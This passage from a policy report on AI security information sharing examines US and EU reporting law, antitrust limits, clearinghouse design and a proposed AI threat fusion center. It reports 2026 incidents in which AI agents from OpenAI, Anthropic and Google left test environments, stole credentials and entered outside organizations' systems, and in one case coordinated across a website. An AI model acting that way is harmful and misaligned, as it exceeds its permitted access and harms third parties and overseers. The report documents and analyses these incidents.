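Most of the opposition to a long renewal of the cyber sharing law is unrelated to cybersecurity. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, will support one only if it bars the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The House's annual defense bill would renew the law through 2035 and define AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Richman (2026) reports in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* that on 3 December the Senate's Republican leader took the first step toward a package that would fund the government and might include the defense bill. Negotiators had not yet released the text, so companies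 did not know whether they would have ten years of protection, a few months or none.

The repeated deadlines seem to have done less damage than industry groups predicted. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though the uncertainty might have deterred organizations thinking of starting. This suggests companies with established relationships will keep sharing through a legal gap. AI developers have had less time to build such relationships, so they probably depend more on the law.

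#### Public records and joint meetings

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, including what companies have told an agency. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts information that companies share under it from federal and state disclosure rules, but that exemption may not cover an account of how a developer's agent got out of a test. The developer would then have to rely on older exemptions, such as the one for confidential business information, and the agency or a court could decide that they don't apply.

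Federal law generally requires outside groups that advise the government to meet in public and make their records available. The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council gave companies and officials an exception so they could discuss weak points in private. The Department of Homeland Security abolished the council in March 2025 and was planning a replacement by early 2026. A developer can still call CISA about a flaw, because a single company passing on facts is not an advisory group. But if ten companies and two agencies met to agree on recommendations, they might have to do so in public. Those rules would make it harder to copy Japan's working group, which meets in confidence.

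#### Classified information

Classification mainly blocks information going from the government to developers. An agency cannot pass on secret intelligence unless someone at the company has a security clearance and the company has a secure place to receive it. Hersman argues that existing forums lack the legal authority and classified computers for this, and have too few people with high clearances. Her main concern is biology, where attacks are so rare that developers have few real cases from which to learn what to block. Intelligence agencies may know what hostile states are trying to make, but they have no established channel for telling developers. The agencies also need developers' reports of suspicious users.

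A classified channel would be expensive, and CISA stopped sending classified indicators to infrastructure companies because it saw too little benefit. Classification could also exclude the people best placed to act, since foreign researchers usually cannot get a US clearance. The June order created a similar problem by covering Anthropic's own foreign employees, who might have been needed to fix the jailbreak. Lutnick exempted them for Mythos 5 only after two weeks.

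Still, a working channel might have made the events of June less damaging. Lutnick gave Anthropic no specific reasons in the letter, and the public does not know whether secrecy rules prevented him. If they did, officials could have used such a channel to show the evidence to a few cleared engineers, who could have judged whether the flaw was as minor as the company believed.

### What competitors may discuss

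US antitrust law does not generally stop competitors from warning each other about attacks. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise concerns, and the 2015 law added explicit protection. But that law does not permit price-fixing, boycotts or the exchange of customer lists or future competitive plans, and some warnings that would be useful to AI developers come close to these activities.

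Developers can easily share jailbreaks with little antitrust risk. They can also share signs that an account is distilling a model, as long as each developer decides for itself whether to block the customer, because an agreement among all of them to refuse the same customer could look like a boycott. Warnings about what an unreleased model can do are harder to share safely, because they may reveal a developer's launch plans to its competitors. Discussing whether to all hold new models until spring would be riskiest, because competitors would then be agreeing to limit supply.

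Lawyers have warned about this last kind of cooperation, according to Infocom. Amodei, who wants developers to slow the progress of the most powerful models, proposed that the government consider an exemption for cooperation on safety. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, thinks no exemption is necessary. OpenAI was already in discussions with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but he did not describe what they were discussing.

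They may both be right, because Amodei's plan goes further than exchanging warnings. Developers can already share jailbreaks and discuss tests, and they can ask the Justice Department for its view of a planned arrangement before they start. An agreement to slow down would be much harder to defend. A security forum does not need an exemption broad enough to allow one, and such an exemption would also make it easier for the largest developers to jointly withhold a cheaper product, which is what their smaller competitors fear.

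### Whether a forum needs the threat of consequences

If the government promised never to act on what companies reported, they could report safely but might have little reason to share bad news or fix the problems they found. Representative Ami Bera raised a version of this problem at the July hearing, asking whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the voluntary path in the June executive order.

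There is some evidence that this kind of pressure works. By 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new safeguard that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. It also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, to send it threat intelligence before publication and to take part in the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, and Anthropic might have offered part of the rest without the pressure. However, the new safeguard blocked harmless coding requests more often, and defenders had lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks or longer.

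The threat of restriction is better suited to information that officials can check themselves. They can see a model's release, so they can punish a developer that skips the review. But they cannot see when an agent leaves a test environment overnight and does no obvious damage. They also cannot easily check whether Anthropic keeps its promise to report "significant" jailbreaks, since Anthropic decides which ones are significant. Fear of a restriction is more likely to discourage reports of such hidden problems than to produce them.

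To encourage sharing, governments should probably penalize developers for not reporting a problem or failing to fix it, without using the reports against them. The EU can already fine developers that break their reporting duties. In the United States, developers would also need to know how serious a flaw must be before the government steps in. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would rate jailbreaks by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find.

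Even this scale might not have settled the June dispute. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique added almost nothing to what other models could do, so it would have scored low on the first measure. But it needed only a simple request to fix code, so officials could have scored it high for ease of use. The developers and the government would have to agree in advance on how much each measure counts and what score would justify restricting a model.

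## Which channels carried the news of the 2026 incidents

Between April and July 2026, AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI got into the computers of outside organizations without permission. Most of this happened while the developers were testing what the models could do. Officials could not have seen these events directly, so the news depended on whether each developer noticed, whom it told and how soon. Four cases allow a rough comparison of voluntary channels with legal duties to report.

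### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI had several chances to notice a problem before its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an internal team saw an agent reaching the internet without permission around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. On-call staff traced it to a test of the models' hacking ability but advised that the test could continue. After another alarm on 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline. On 6 July it reported a flaw in the system's software to the maker, JFrog, and on 7 July it resumed the tests. The managers responsible for incident response did not yet know how much the agents were cooperating.

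The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and the company detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack run from start to finish by AI agents and advises users to replace their access tokens. The company had also reported the attack to law enforcement. But it did not know whose model was behind the attack, so it could not tell which developer to contact.

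OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July. The next day it contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials that its agents had been using. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, learned that it had already done so, and so found out that its own agents were the attackers. Each company had half of the evidence, and they put it together more or less by luck.

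OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly on 21 July. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had already started to contain the attack when the two teams made contact. OpenAI's notice to Hugging Face therefore helped the investigation by identifying the attacker, but it came too late to limit the damage. A week after the public disclosure, OpenAI said its agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and that it would keep notifying the owners of such services directly.

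OpenAI and Anthropic each told the European Commission about their incidents before telling the public, Commission officials said on 31 July, according to TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*. OpenAI only made the connection on 20 July, so its notice must have reached the Commission that day or the next. The AI Act's reporting duty already applied, though the Commission could not yet enforce it. The officials described an exchange with the company and were still considering more formal steps, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had filed an incident report or simply told them.

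The fullest accounts came on 26 August, when OpenAI published a 37-page report and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published another 91 pages. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked the two groups to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the alarms of May and June and OpenAI's handling of notifications. OpenAI described the alarms in its own report, so Axios could report in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had failed to act on them.

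### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got into non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found the breach only after the Hugging Face attack, when it reviewed what it called "misaligned model activity", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

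Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the later dates, which come from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the email the following afternoon during a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They started to verify it after the weekend and confirmed the flaw on 15 September.

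Services Australia told the national cyber security center the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. But the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 23 September and said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell his government.

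In its email, OpenAI told the agency what the model had read and that it had created a small test file on the server, and reported no sign that it had seen patient records. OpenAI also offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But it presented the incident as a security vulnerability and sent the email to a mailbox for vulnerabilities, so a busy reader could easily have taken it for a routine flaw report. An intrusion into a government server by a foreign company's AI agent would normally be reported by phone.

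OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and then at least 29 days to report it by email. A legal deadline would mainly have shortened the reporting delay. If the EU's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches had applied, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by 17 August, more than three weeks earlier than it did. But the breach might not have counted as serious. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called its impact "relatively minor", and no personal Medicare records appear to have been exposed. Apparently no Australian law required OpenAI to report the breach, though the government is considering a dedicated AI safety law for 2027.

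### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's public statement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching the records of 141,006 test runs on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day after seeing signs of a problem. By 24 July it had found three incidents in which a model had entered a real organization's systems, the earliest of them in April.

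On Monday 27 July, Anthropic notified the three organizations and Irregular, the security firm whose test environment the models had been using. When Anthropic published its account on 30 July, it had reached only two of the three organizations, neither of which had detected the break-in.

Anthropic told the Commission before publication, but the date is unknown because Anthropic's account does not mention notifying any government. It has not been established whether Anthropic or OpenAI told a US federal or state agency, or when.

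Three days, including a weekend, is a reasonable time to identify and contact three victims, but by then the organization affected in April had gone at least 88 days without knowing that someone had been inside its systems. In the most serious of the three incidents, the model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Victims have no reason to change stolen credentials until they learn of the theft. Anthropic's search took only two days, so it could probably have found the first break-in months earlier. Anthropic conceded that it and Irregular could have reviewed the records more thoroughly.

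### Google's three breaches

Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, during tests that Irregular ran. The public learned of it on 18 September, when Google confirmed a report in the Wall Street Journal. According to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, Irregular said it had told the affected developers in late July. Google said it had notified "authorities" and ensured that the three companies knew, but it did not name the authorities or give any dates, so it may have done this in July or only after journalists started asking.

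Google saw no need for an announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended and the model had stopped by itself each time, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Those are better reasons not to worry much about Gemini than to stay silent, because the test environment had an opening to the internet however well the model behaved, and another developer's model might not have stopped. Anthropic's Opus 4.7, for example, continued after recognizing that its target was real.

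### The four cases compared

In the table, "discovery" means discovery by the developer. The days run to the first notice that the developer gave the victim.

| Case | Event | Discovery | First notice to the victim | First notice to a government | Channel | Duty or choice | Days elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Suspicious activity on 19 July, linked to the attack on 20 July | 20 July | From Hugging Face to law enforcement, by 16 July. From OpenAI to the European Commission, 20 or 21 July | Direct contact with both | Victim: apparently choice. Commission: duty, not yet enforceable | 7 from the end of the attack, 1 from the first suspicion |
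| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September, since the victim was a government agency | Public mailbox for security tips | Apparently choice | 83 from the breach, at least 29 from discovery |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April, exact dates unknown | 24 July | 27 July, though one victim had not been reached by 30 July | To the European Commission before 30 July, exact date unknown | Direct contact with both | Victims: apparently choice. Commission: duty, not yet enforceable | 88 to 117 from the earliest breach, 3 from discovery |
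| Google's three breaches | May, exact dates unknown | Unknown. Irregular told developers in late July | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Four cases are too few for averages, and they happened under different laws. The table also depends on what people chose to reveal, and it omits any developer that never searched its records. Anthropic's long delay is visible because Anthropic searched its old records and published the dates. Google's row is nearly empty because Google published almost nothing.

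Not every incident came out through a developer's own search. The press exposed Google's, and four outside researchers uncovered a case in which thousands of OpenAI agents had left each other messages on a German website. Anthropic reported a fourth break-in after one of its researchers resigned over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat. There are probably other incidents that nobody has found or disclosed.

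### Whether a warning reached another developer in time

The most effective warning to other developers was a public statement by OpenAI. Two days later, Anthropic had stopped its tests and was searching its own records. This was operational cooperation of a sort, since a developer learned of a danger from a competitor and acted on it. But because the statement was public, an attacker could read it at the same time as Anthropic.

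The next warning seems to have gone through a contractor, Irregular. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told the other affected developers in late July. Anthropic's notice probably prompted Irregular's, though Irregular had helped with Anthropic's review and may have known a few days earlier. Irregular was well placed to pass on the news because it knew which customers had used the same tests. It did for them roughly what a sharing forum would do, but it would not have warned a developer that used a different contractor.

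Both warnings came after the break-ins described here, too late to help the companies whose systems models had entered in April and May. They could still prevent another break-in, and Irregular says it has fixed the known problems.

OpenAI saw an agent on the internet without permission about eight weeks before its public statement. If it had promptly warned the other members of the Frontier Model Forum, whose sharing agreement was already a year old, and Anthropic had searched as quickly as it did in July, Anthropic could have found the April break-in before the end of May. This assumes that Anthropic would have stopped work over one odd event at a competitor. OpenAI saw the event first-hand and did not stop its own tests, so it is hard to be confident that anyone else would have.

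There is no public evidence that the Forum carried a warning about any of these cases. Its exchanges are confidential, so members may have sent one. But Anthropic attributes its search to OpenAI's public statement, which suggests that no private message had prompted it to search sooner. Gold Eagle was poorly suited to carry such warnings because it opened only after the Hugging Face attack and handles software flaws, not attacks.

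The established channel for reporting software flaws worked quickly. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw in JFrog's software a day after the alarm of 5 July. Security teams have long practice in reporting flaws to software makers, and a developer knows whom to contact and what to send. OpenAI had no such routine for telling a competitor that its agents were getting out of their test environment. The report to JFrog could not replace that warning, because within days the agents had found a different flaw in the same software. Other developers needed to hear about the agents' persistence.

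### Whether legal duties brought faster or fuller notices

OpenAI notified the Commission within about a day of linking its agents to the attack, and Anthropic did so within six days of finding its three incidents. Australia waited at least 29 days for a notice that apparently no law required. This timing is consistent with the idea that reporting duties speed up notification.

OpenAI told Hugging Face as promptly as it told the Commission, and Anthropic contacted its victims within three days, apparently without a legal duty in either case. Publicity may explain the timing better than the law does. Hugging Face had already described the attack in public, and Anthropic was about to publish its own account, so neither developer had much to gain by delaying its report to officials. By contrast, nobody outside OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach in August. The size of OpenAI's review may also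 have slowed the company down, since the review covered billions of runs and turned up activity on several services.

Comparing cases that involve the same company and the same law is more useful. On 7 September a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the German website, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). The agents had been active there from 11 May to 2 July. The spokesman would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether it came before the researchers' findings or because of them.

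In the other case, known as the "RubyGems" incident, a spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI was in contact with the Commission but had not filed a formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The duty to report serious incidents did not reliably produce a report, whether OpenAI broke the rule or reasonably judged that the incident fell below the threshold, which is unclear.

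OpenAI has responded by drafting its own criteria for when and how developers should report such incidents. Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the criteria to serve the wider AI community. Clearer criteria would help, and OpenAI now has more experience of these incidents than most developers. But if regulators adopted its draft, a company under scrutiny for its own reporting would have decided what other companies must report.

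The legal notices are not public, so nobody outside the Commission and the companies can check whether they contain more than the public accounts. All the information from OpenAI and Anthropic in the timelines above comes from accounts they published voluntarily or from an email that a government later released. Those accounts include facts that embarrassed the companies, such as OpenAI's decision to let a test continue after an alarm. A formal report could well contain more, including the victims' names. Its main advantage is that the Commission can ask questions and later penalize a false answer, whereas readers of a company's blog post have to take the company's word.

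A duty to report would make the biggest difference where a developer sees no reason to speak, as with Google, whose public account is a few sentences from a spokesperson and a vice-president. Google has reporting duties under the AI Act, and the Commission may be one of the "authorities" it notified. If so, officials may know every date missing from the table.

The AI Act's coverage of future incidents is uncertain. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack but that developers may not have to report later incidents. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-October the AI Office was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that lawyers disagreed about how far the Act reached. Unreleased models are one likely difficulty. An internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release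 did most of the damage at Hugging Face, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. One of Anthropic's three incidents involved only an internal research model. If the Act does not cover such models, the victims of a test that goes wrong will still depend on the developer choosing to tell them.

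## Which design features make a platform effective

OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal waited almost 36 hours because staff checked the mailbox once a day. A phone line staffed overnight would have prevented most of the delay, but it would have meant paying for a night shift. Most design choices involve similar trade-offs, and a choice that suits reports of software flaws may be wrong for reports of a runaway agent.

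### Mission and membership

Katie Moussouris would start with a narrow mission. She told Cybersecurity Dive that the full list of critical infrastructure software and important open-source packages is far more than one organization can handle. In her Luta Security essay, she advises new programs to handle known bugs first, which will reveal gaps in their process before anyone entrusts them with new bugs.

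A platform with a narrow mission can't accept some important reports. Gold Eagle accepts software flaws but not attacks in progress, so a developer could not use it to report that agents were escaping a test. The EU's reporting platform under the Cyber Resilience Act opened for compulsory reports only. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, will add voluntary reports later, according to ComplexDiscovery. Until then, a company with a near miss has to contact ENISA or a national team another way. Having several narrow platforms also makes it harder to know whom to contact. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard told Cybersecurity Dive that he expects "some flowchart about who you tell in what order" for every flaw. A broad platform would simplify reporting, but it would need staff who understand both stolen model weights and turbine software.

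Secrets are harder to keep on a platform with more members. Jericho (2026) argues in *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* that an embargo, an agreement to keep a flaw secret until a set date, is much more likely to hold between two companies than among 20. If each member independently had a 1 percent chance of leaking a given flaw early, the chance of a leak would be about 2 percent with two members, 18 percent with 20 and 63 percent with 100.

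Embargoed information can leak without anyone acting in bad faith. In spring 2026, the finder of "Dirty Frag", a serious flaw in the Linux kernel, reported it under an embargo. After a fix appeared in the public code, an outsider worked out what it was for and published a working exploit five days before the embargo was due to end. Open-source projects usually make their fixes in public, so a platform that handles their flaws cannot count on much secrecy once work on a fix begins.

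One compromise is to share the technical details with a small inner circle of members and send a large outer circle only an instruction, such as to install a certain update tonight. A town's water department can follow that instruction without knowing how the exploit works. But it has to trust advice it cannot check, and it stays exposed until the advice arrives.

Akrites, a Linux Foundation (2026) project, invites organizations that contribute engineers or money. This discourages members from taking information without giving any, but it would exclude a water department that has neither to spare. Such operators may still benefit without joining, because Akrites has promised to help critical infrastructure install patches.

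### Who receives the reports

Pilots confide in NASA partly because another agency issues their licenses. The United States is moving away from that separation for critical infrastructure. CISA helps to run Gold Eagle, and a 2022 law will require infrastructure companies to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the White House was still reviewing the final rule on 11 November. CISA will also be able to subpoena companies, according to Poireault's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026). The same agency will then be asking companies to share security problems voluntarily and taking action against those that fail to report incidents.

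A separate host has less influence than a regulator, though. Carnegie Mellon's coordinators can tell a software maker about a flaw but cannot order a repair, while a financial regulator can get every bank's attention with one letter.

Wherever the platform sits, members need to know in advance when the host must pass a report to an enforcement body. The 2022 law contains a useful precedent. Regulators generally may not use a report that a company files under the law to punish that company, but CISA may give prosecutors or regulators what it had to obtain by subpoena. Keeping quiet is therefore riskier than reporting. An AI platform could adopt a similar rule and pass on a report only in these cases:

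- People are in physical danger.
- An attack on an outside organization is continuing.
- The member has missed an agreed date for fixing a serious problem.

Members would share less if the list were much longer, but with a much shorter list the platform could conceal a danger that a regulator had the power to stop. Somebody also has to set the date in the third case, and a member will ask for a late date.

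Whether reports should name their source depends on what they describe. According to the law firm Steptoe, people who report flaws through VINCE, the system that Gold Eagle feeds, can stay anonymous or give their contact details if they want to join the discussions with vendors. Anonymity works fairly well for software flaws, because an analyst can test a flaw without knowing who found it. But when an agent has left its test environment, somebody will need to ask what tools it had, so anonymous reports work badly. In such cases, analysts should know the source and remove the name before they circulate the report, even if competitors can sometimes guess it.

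### What members get back

According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), AI companies lack an understanding of classified threat intelligence, and the government lacks the companies' expertise in how models fail. A platform that only collects reports closes at most one of these gaps. Sending information back takes staff time, and every outgoing message can leak. A low-effort minimum would be to tell each contributor within, say, two weeks whether anyone had used the contribution and for what.

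Joint exercises show whether the people named in a plan respond. Services Australia could have tested its mailbox by having a colleague send a harmless message on a Friday evening and timing the reply. Larger exercises, in which companies and agencies talk through an imaginary attack, can reveal disagreements about who decides what, but they occupy the staff who deal with real attacks and often produce another document. A platform with few staff would probably learn more from several surprise test messages than from one large exercise.

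### How many analysts are enough

Analysts are the largest running cost of a good clearinghouse, and that cost is easy to underestimate. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that Carnegie Mellon's coordination center lacked the funding for enough analysts to handle a program of Gold Eagle's size. Without more money, according to the publication, reports could wait weeks or months.

A backlog of reports can grow quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. A clearinghouse receives 5,000 reports a week, and 1,500 remain after its software removes duplicates and errors. Its 30 analysts each clear 20 reports a week, or 600 in total, so the backlog grows by 900 a week. After ten weeks, 9,000 reports are waiting, and a report that arrives then will wait 15 weeks.

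The volume is plausible. The CVE program, the standard public catalog of software flaws, had published over 67,000 new entries in 2026 by mid-September (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*), or about 1,800 a week.

| Arrangement | Reports left after filtering, per week | Reports cleared per week | Growth of the backlog per week | Wait for a new report after ten weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
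| Starting point | 1,500 | 600 | 900 | 15 weeks |
| Better filter | 900 | 600 | 300 | 5 weeks |
| Twice as many analysts | 1,500 | 1,200 | 300 | 2.5 weeks |
| Both | 900 | 1,200 | None | No lasting wait |

The better filter and the extra analysts slow the growth of the backlog equally, but the wait is half as long with the extra analysts because they work through the queue twice as fast. To stop the growth with only one of these changes, the clearinghouse would need either 75 analysts or a filter that leaves no more than 600 reports to review.

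Filtering costs less than hiring, but the filter will sometimes reject a report of a dangerous flaw. If 1 percent of the 600 additional reports it removes each week described dangerous flaws, six such reports would go unread every week. CyberScoop's *Found fast, fixed slow*, an opinion piece that draws on the experience of the disclosure company HackerOne, notes that experienced reviewers often disagree with AI severity ratings because a model lacks information about how a project's software is used. The clearinghouse could have an analyst read a random sample of the rejected reports each week to estimate how often the filter is wrong.

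The order in which analysts review reports also matters. Suppose 200 of the 1,500 reports are urgent and the filter can recognize them. If analysts take those first, an urgent report waits less than a week, even while the total backlog grows. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, called for "ruthless prioritization" in August, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. But some low-priority reports will never reach an analyst, and a few of those will turn out to be serious.

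Faster sorting can also move the backlog from analysts to maintainers. If half of the 600 reports cleared each week need a repair and maintainers can manage 100 repairs a week, their backlog grows by 200 a week. Doubling the number of analysts would raise that to 500. The opinion piece calls a body that finds flaws without getting them fixed "a backlog generator". At some point, it therefore makes more sense to fund an engineer who writes patches than another analyst.

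Public funding for either job may become easier to get. A senior Democratic staff member on the House Homeland Security Committee said on 2 December that the incoming majority would try to reverse cuts to federal agencies and speed up cybersecurity hiring, according to MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act*.

### The danger of storing unpatched flaws together

The 9,000 waiting reports would also be useful to an attacker. Moussouris argues that a clearinghouse would put in one place many unknown flaws that an attacker would otherwise have to break into more than a thousand software companies and open-source projects to find. She advises anyone who runs such a system to restrict access strictly and plan for a breach. Government agencies have made basic mistakes in restricting access before. She mentions that keys to CISA's cloud systems sat in a public code repository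 for six months.

The usual replies are to keep flaws for a short time and to avoid keeping them all in one place.

#### Short retention

A clearinghouse could delete the technical details of a flaw once the software's maker has received them. The number of reports it holds would then depend on how fast it processes them. If it received 1,500 reports a week and kept each for two weeks, it would hold 3,000 at a time. With the queue in the example, it would hold 9,000 after ten weeks, and the number would keep growing. A clearinghouse can therefore keep a promise of short retention only if it has enough analysts.

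Keeping a flaw secret for months also brings less benefit than it used to. Jericho recalls that at least six researchers independently found the same Windows flaw in 2009. AI tools make such coincidences more likely. The longer a report is withheld, the more likely an attacker is to find the flaw without breaking into anything.

#### Split storage

The EU divides the handling of vulnerability reports among national teams. Under an amended draft of the Cyber Resilience Act described by CyberMaterial, manufacturers report a flaw to their national response team, which passes it on through a platform run by ENISA. Each team can have its own entry point. The plan still drew complaints that ENISA would become a target for hostile states and criminals, and senior figures at more than 50 organizations had objected to telling governments about unpatched flaws within 24 hours, according to ITPro's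 *New EU vulnerability disclosure rules deemed an "unnecessary risk"*.

The final rules let the team that first receives a report delay passing it on. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide, it may do so because of what the report contains, because a team due to receive it cannot keep it secure, or because somebody has compromised the platform. The delay protects sensitive information but leaves other countries uninformed.

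EU reports are also less valuable to a thief than Gold Eagle's might be. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the mandatory vulnerability reports cover only flaws that attackers are already exploiting, so at least one attacker knows each of them. A clearinghouse for flaws discovered by AI may hold some that no attacker has found.

A more thorough split would leave the details with whoever found the flaw and give the clearinghouse only an index for spotting duplicates. But AI makes even an index dangerous. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the security company Aisle gave small, cheap models the pieces of code that contained some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight models detected the main one, in the FreeBSD operating system. Searching a whole operating system is much harder than checking one piece of code, so a thief who stole an index that named the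 piece would be spared much of the work. The index would have to be vaguer, which would make it miss more duplicates.

#### A breach at the Treasury

On 24 November 2026 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, disclosed that someone had gained access to a limited part of its systems. It took some systems offline and did not say who was responsible or how they got in, according to CyberScoop's *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline*. It also had not confirmed whether anyone took data, according to IBTimes UK's *US Treasury's FinCEN Investigates Unauthorised Access to Some Systems* (2026). No public information connects the breach with Gold Eagle, which opens its cases in Carnegie Mellon's system.

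The breach illustrates an advantage of making reporting mandatory. FinCEN extended some deadlines to 30 December, but the law still requires banks to file their reports. If thieves broke into a voluntary clearinghouse, its members could stop reporting flaws.

Some companies worry that the government will keep a reported flaw secret so its own hackers can use it. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* excludes flaws reported under it from the procedure agencies use to decide whether to keep a flaw secret. Qualifying Gold Eagle reports enter the same disclosure program, so the exclusion probably covers them. It would be worth stating this explicitly, because the Pentagon is one of Gold Eagle's managers.

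### Hersman's AI threat fusion center

Rebecca Hersman, a GovAI researcher and former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposes an AI threat fusion center where intelligence agencies and frontier AI developers would exchange classified information about people who try to misuse AI. No clearinghouse could handle this information. The center would start with biological threats, also prioritize chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, and leave most cyber threats to existing bodies.

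An invented case illustrates the gap she describes. An intelligence agency learns that a hostile state's laboratory is stuck on one step in making a toxin. A developer has noticed odd questions about that step from a group of accounts, but the questions look like ordinary chemistry. Neither can recognize the danger alone, and the agency has no established way to tell the developer what to look for.

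#### Members and tasks

Frontier developers and intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency and the CIA would be members of the center, and CAISI would take part. The center would exchange staff with bodies such as the Defense Department, and companies and government would govern it together. Allied countries could connect to it later through existing networks, since negotiating a fully joint body with them would take too long.

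The center's staff would distribute threat information every day, write risk assessments and run classified tests of frontier models. They would also receive developers' reports of suspicious behavior, advise on whether certain scientific data is too dangerous to publish, and pass on warnings in a crisis. Developers would send information such as patterns in attackers' behavior, high-risk prompts and findings about what their models can do, but not trade secrets or logs that identify users.

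#### Handling of classified material

Security clearances are slow to get and limited to US citizens, so Hersman expects only a small core of cleared experts. Others could get a "read-on", a one-time permission to see a particular secret. Analysts would also write "tear line" reports, which include a less secret version that more people may read. In the toxin case, the secret part might explain how a spy learned of the laboratory's problem, while the part for developers would list only the questions to watch for. Secrets would also drop to lower classification levels on a schedule. The center would have its own secure rooms and classified computers.

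#### How the proposal holds up

The two-way exchange of information is the best part of Hersman's design because each side would get something it cannot get elsewhere. A small membership suits the subject. Hersman includes exercises for both daily work and crises. She also proposes sharing staffing costs with the companies, which matters because a biologist with a high security clearance and knowledge of AI is hard to hire on a government salary.

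The center's mission is broader than it seems, because the center would start with one subject but have about six jobs, and it could quickly add topics and members. Writing tear-line reports about biology would be enough work for a new team, and testing models could wait.

The proposed center does not yet have a host, and Hersman lists finding one among the first tasks. She wants the center kept separate from foreign intelligence collection and domestic law enforcement. But it would also run classified tests of models, and the June restrictions showed that officials may impose restrictions when they think a model is dangerous. She proposes firewalls to prevent punitive use of shared information, along with safe harbors for liability and export controls. The export protection is necessary because telling a foreign colleague about a dangerous finding can be an offense. Some of these protections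 might require legislation from Congress, so they could take effect after the center opens.

Hersman's firewall also needs an exception because, read literally, it would stop law enforcement from using shared information to punish anyone. If a developer reported a customer who seemed to be making a pathogen, the police would have to act. The firewall should protect the developer that made the report and leave the authorities free to pursue the customer.

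The center would have difficulty keeping developers anonymous. Hersman suggests removing the companies' names and mixing their data inside the center, which would reduce antitrust concerns, but the few developers involved could often guess the source. Outsiders already cannot check the Frontier Model Forum's successes, and this center would be even harder to check because most of its work would be secret by law. Hersman writes that organizational change wastes time and money if nobody tests whether it reduces risk, but she does not name a measure. An inspector with a security clearance could at least publish totals, such as how many warnings developers received and how many they used.

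### Measures of success, and how to game them

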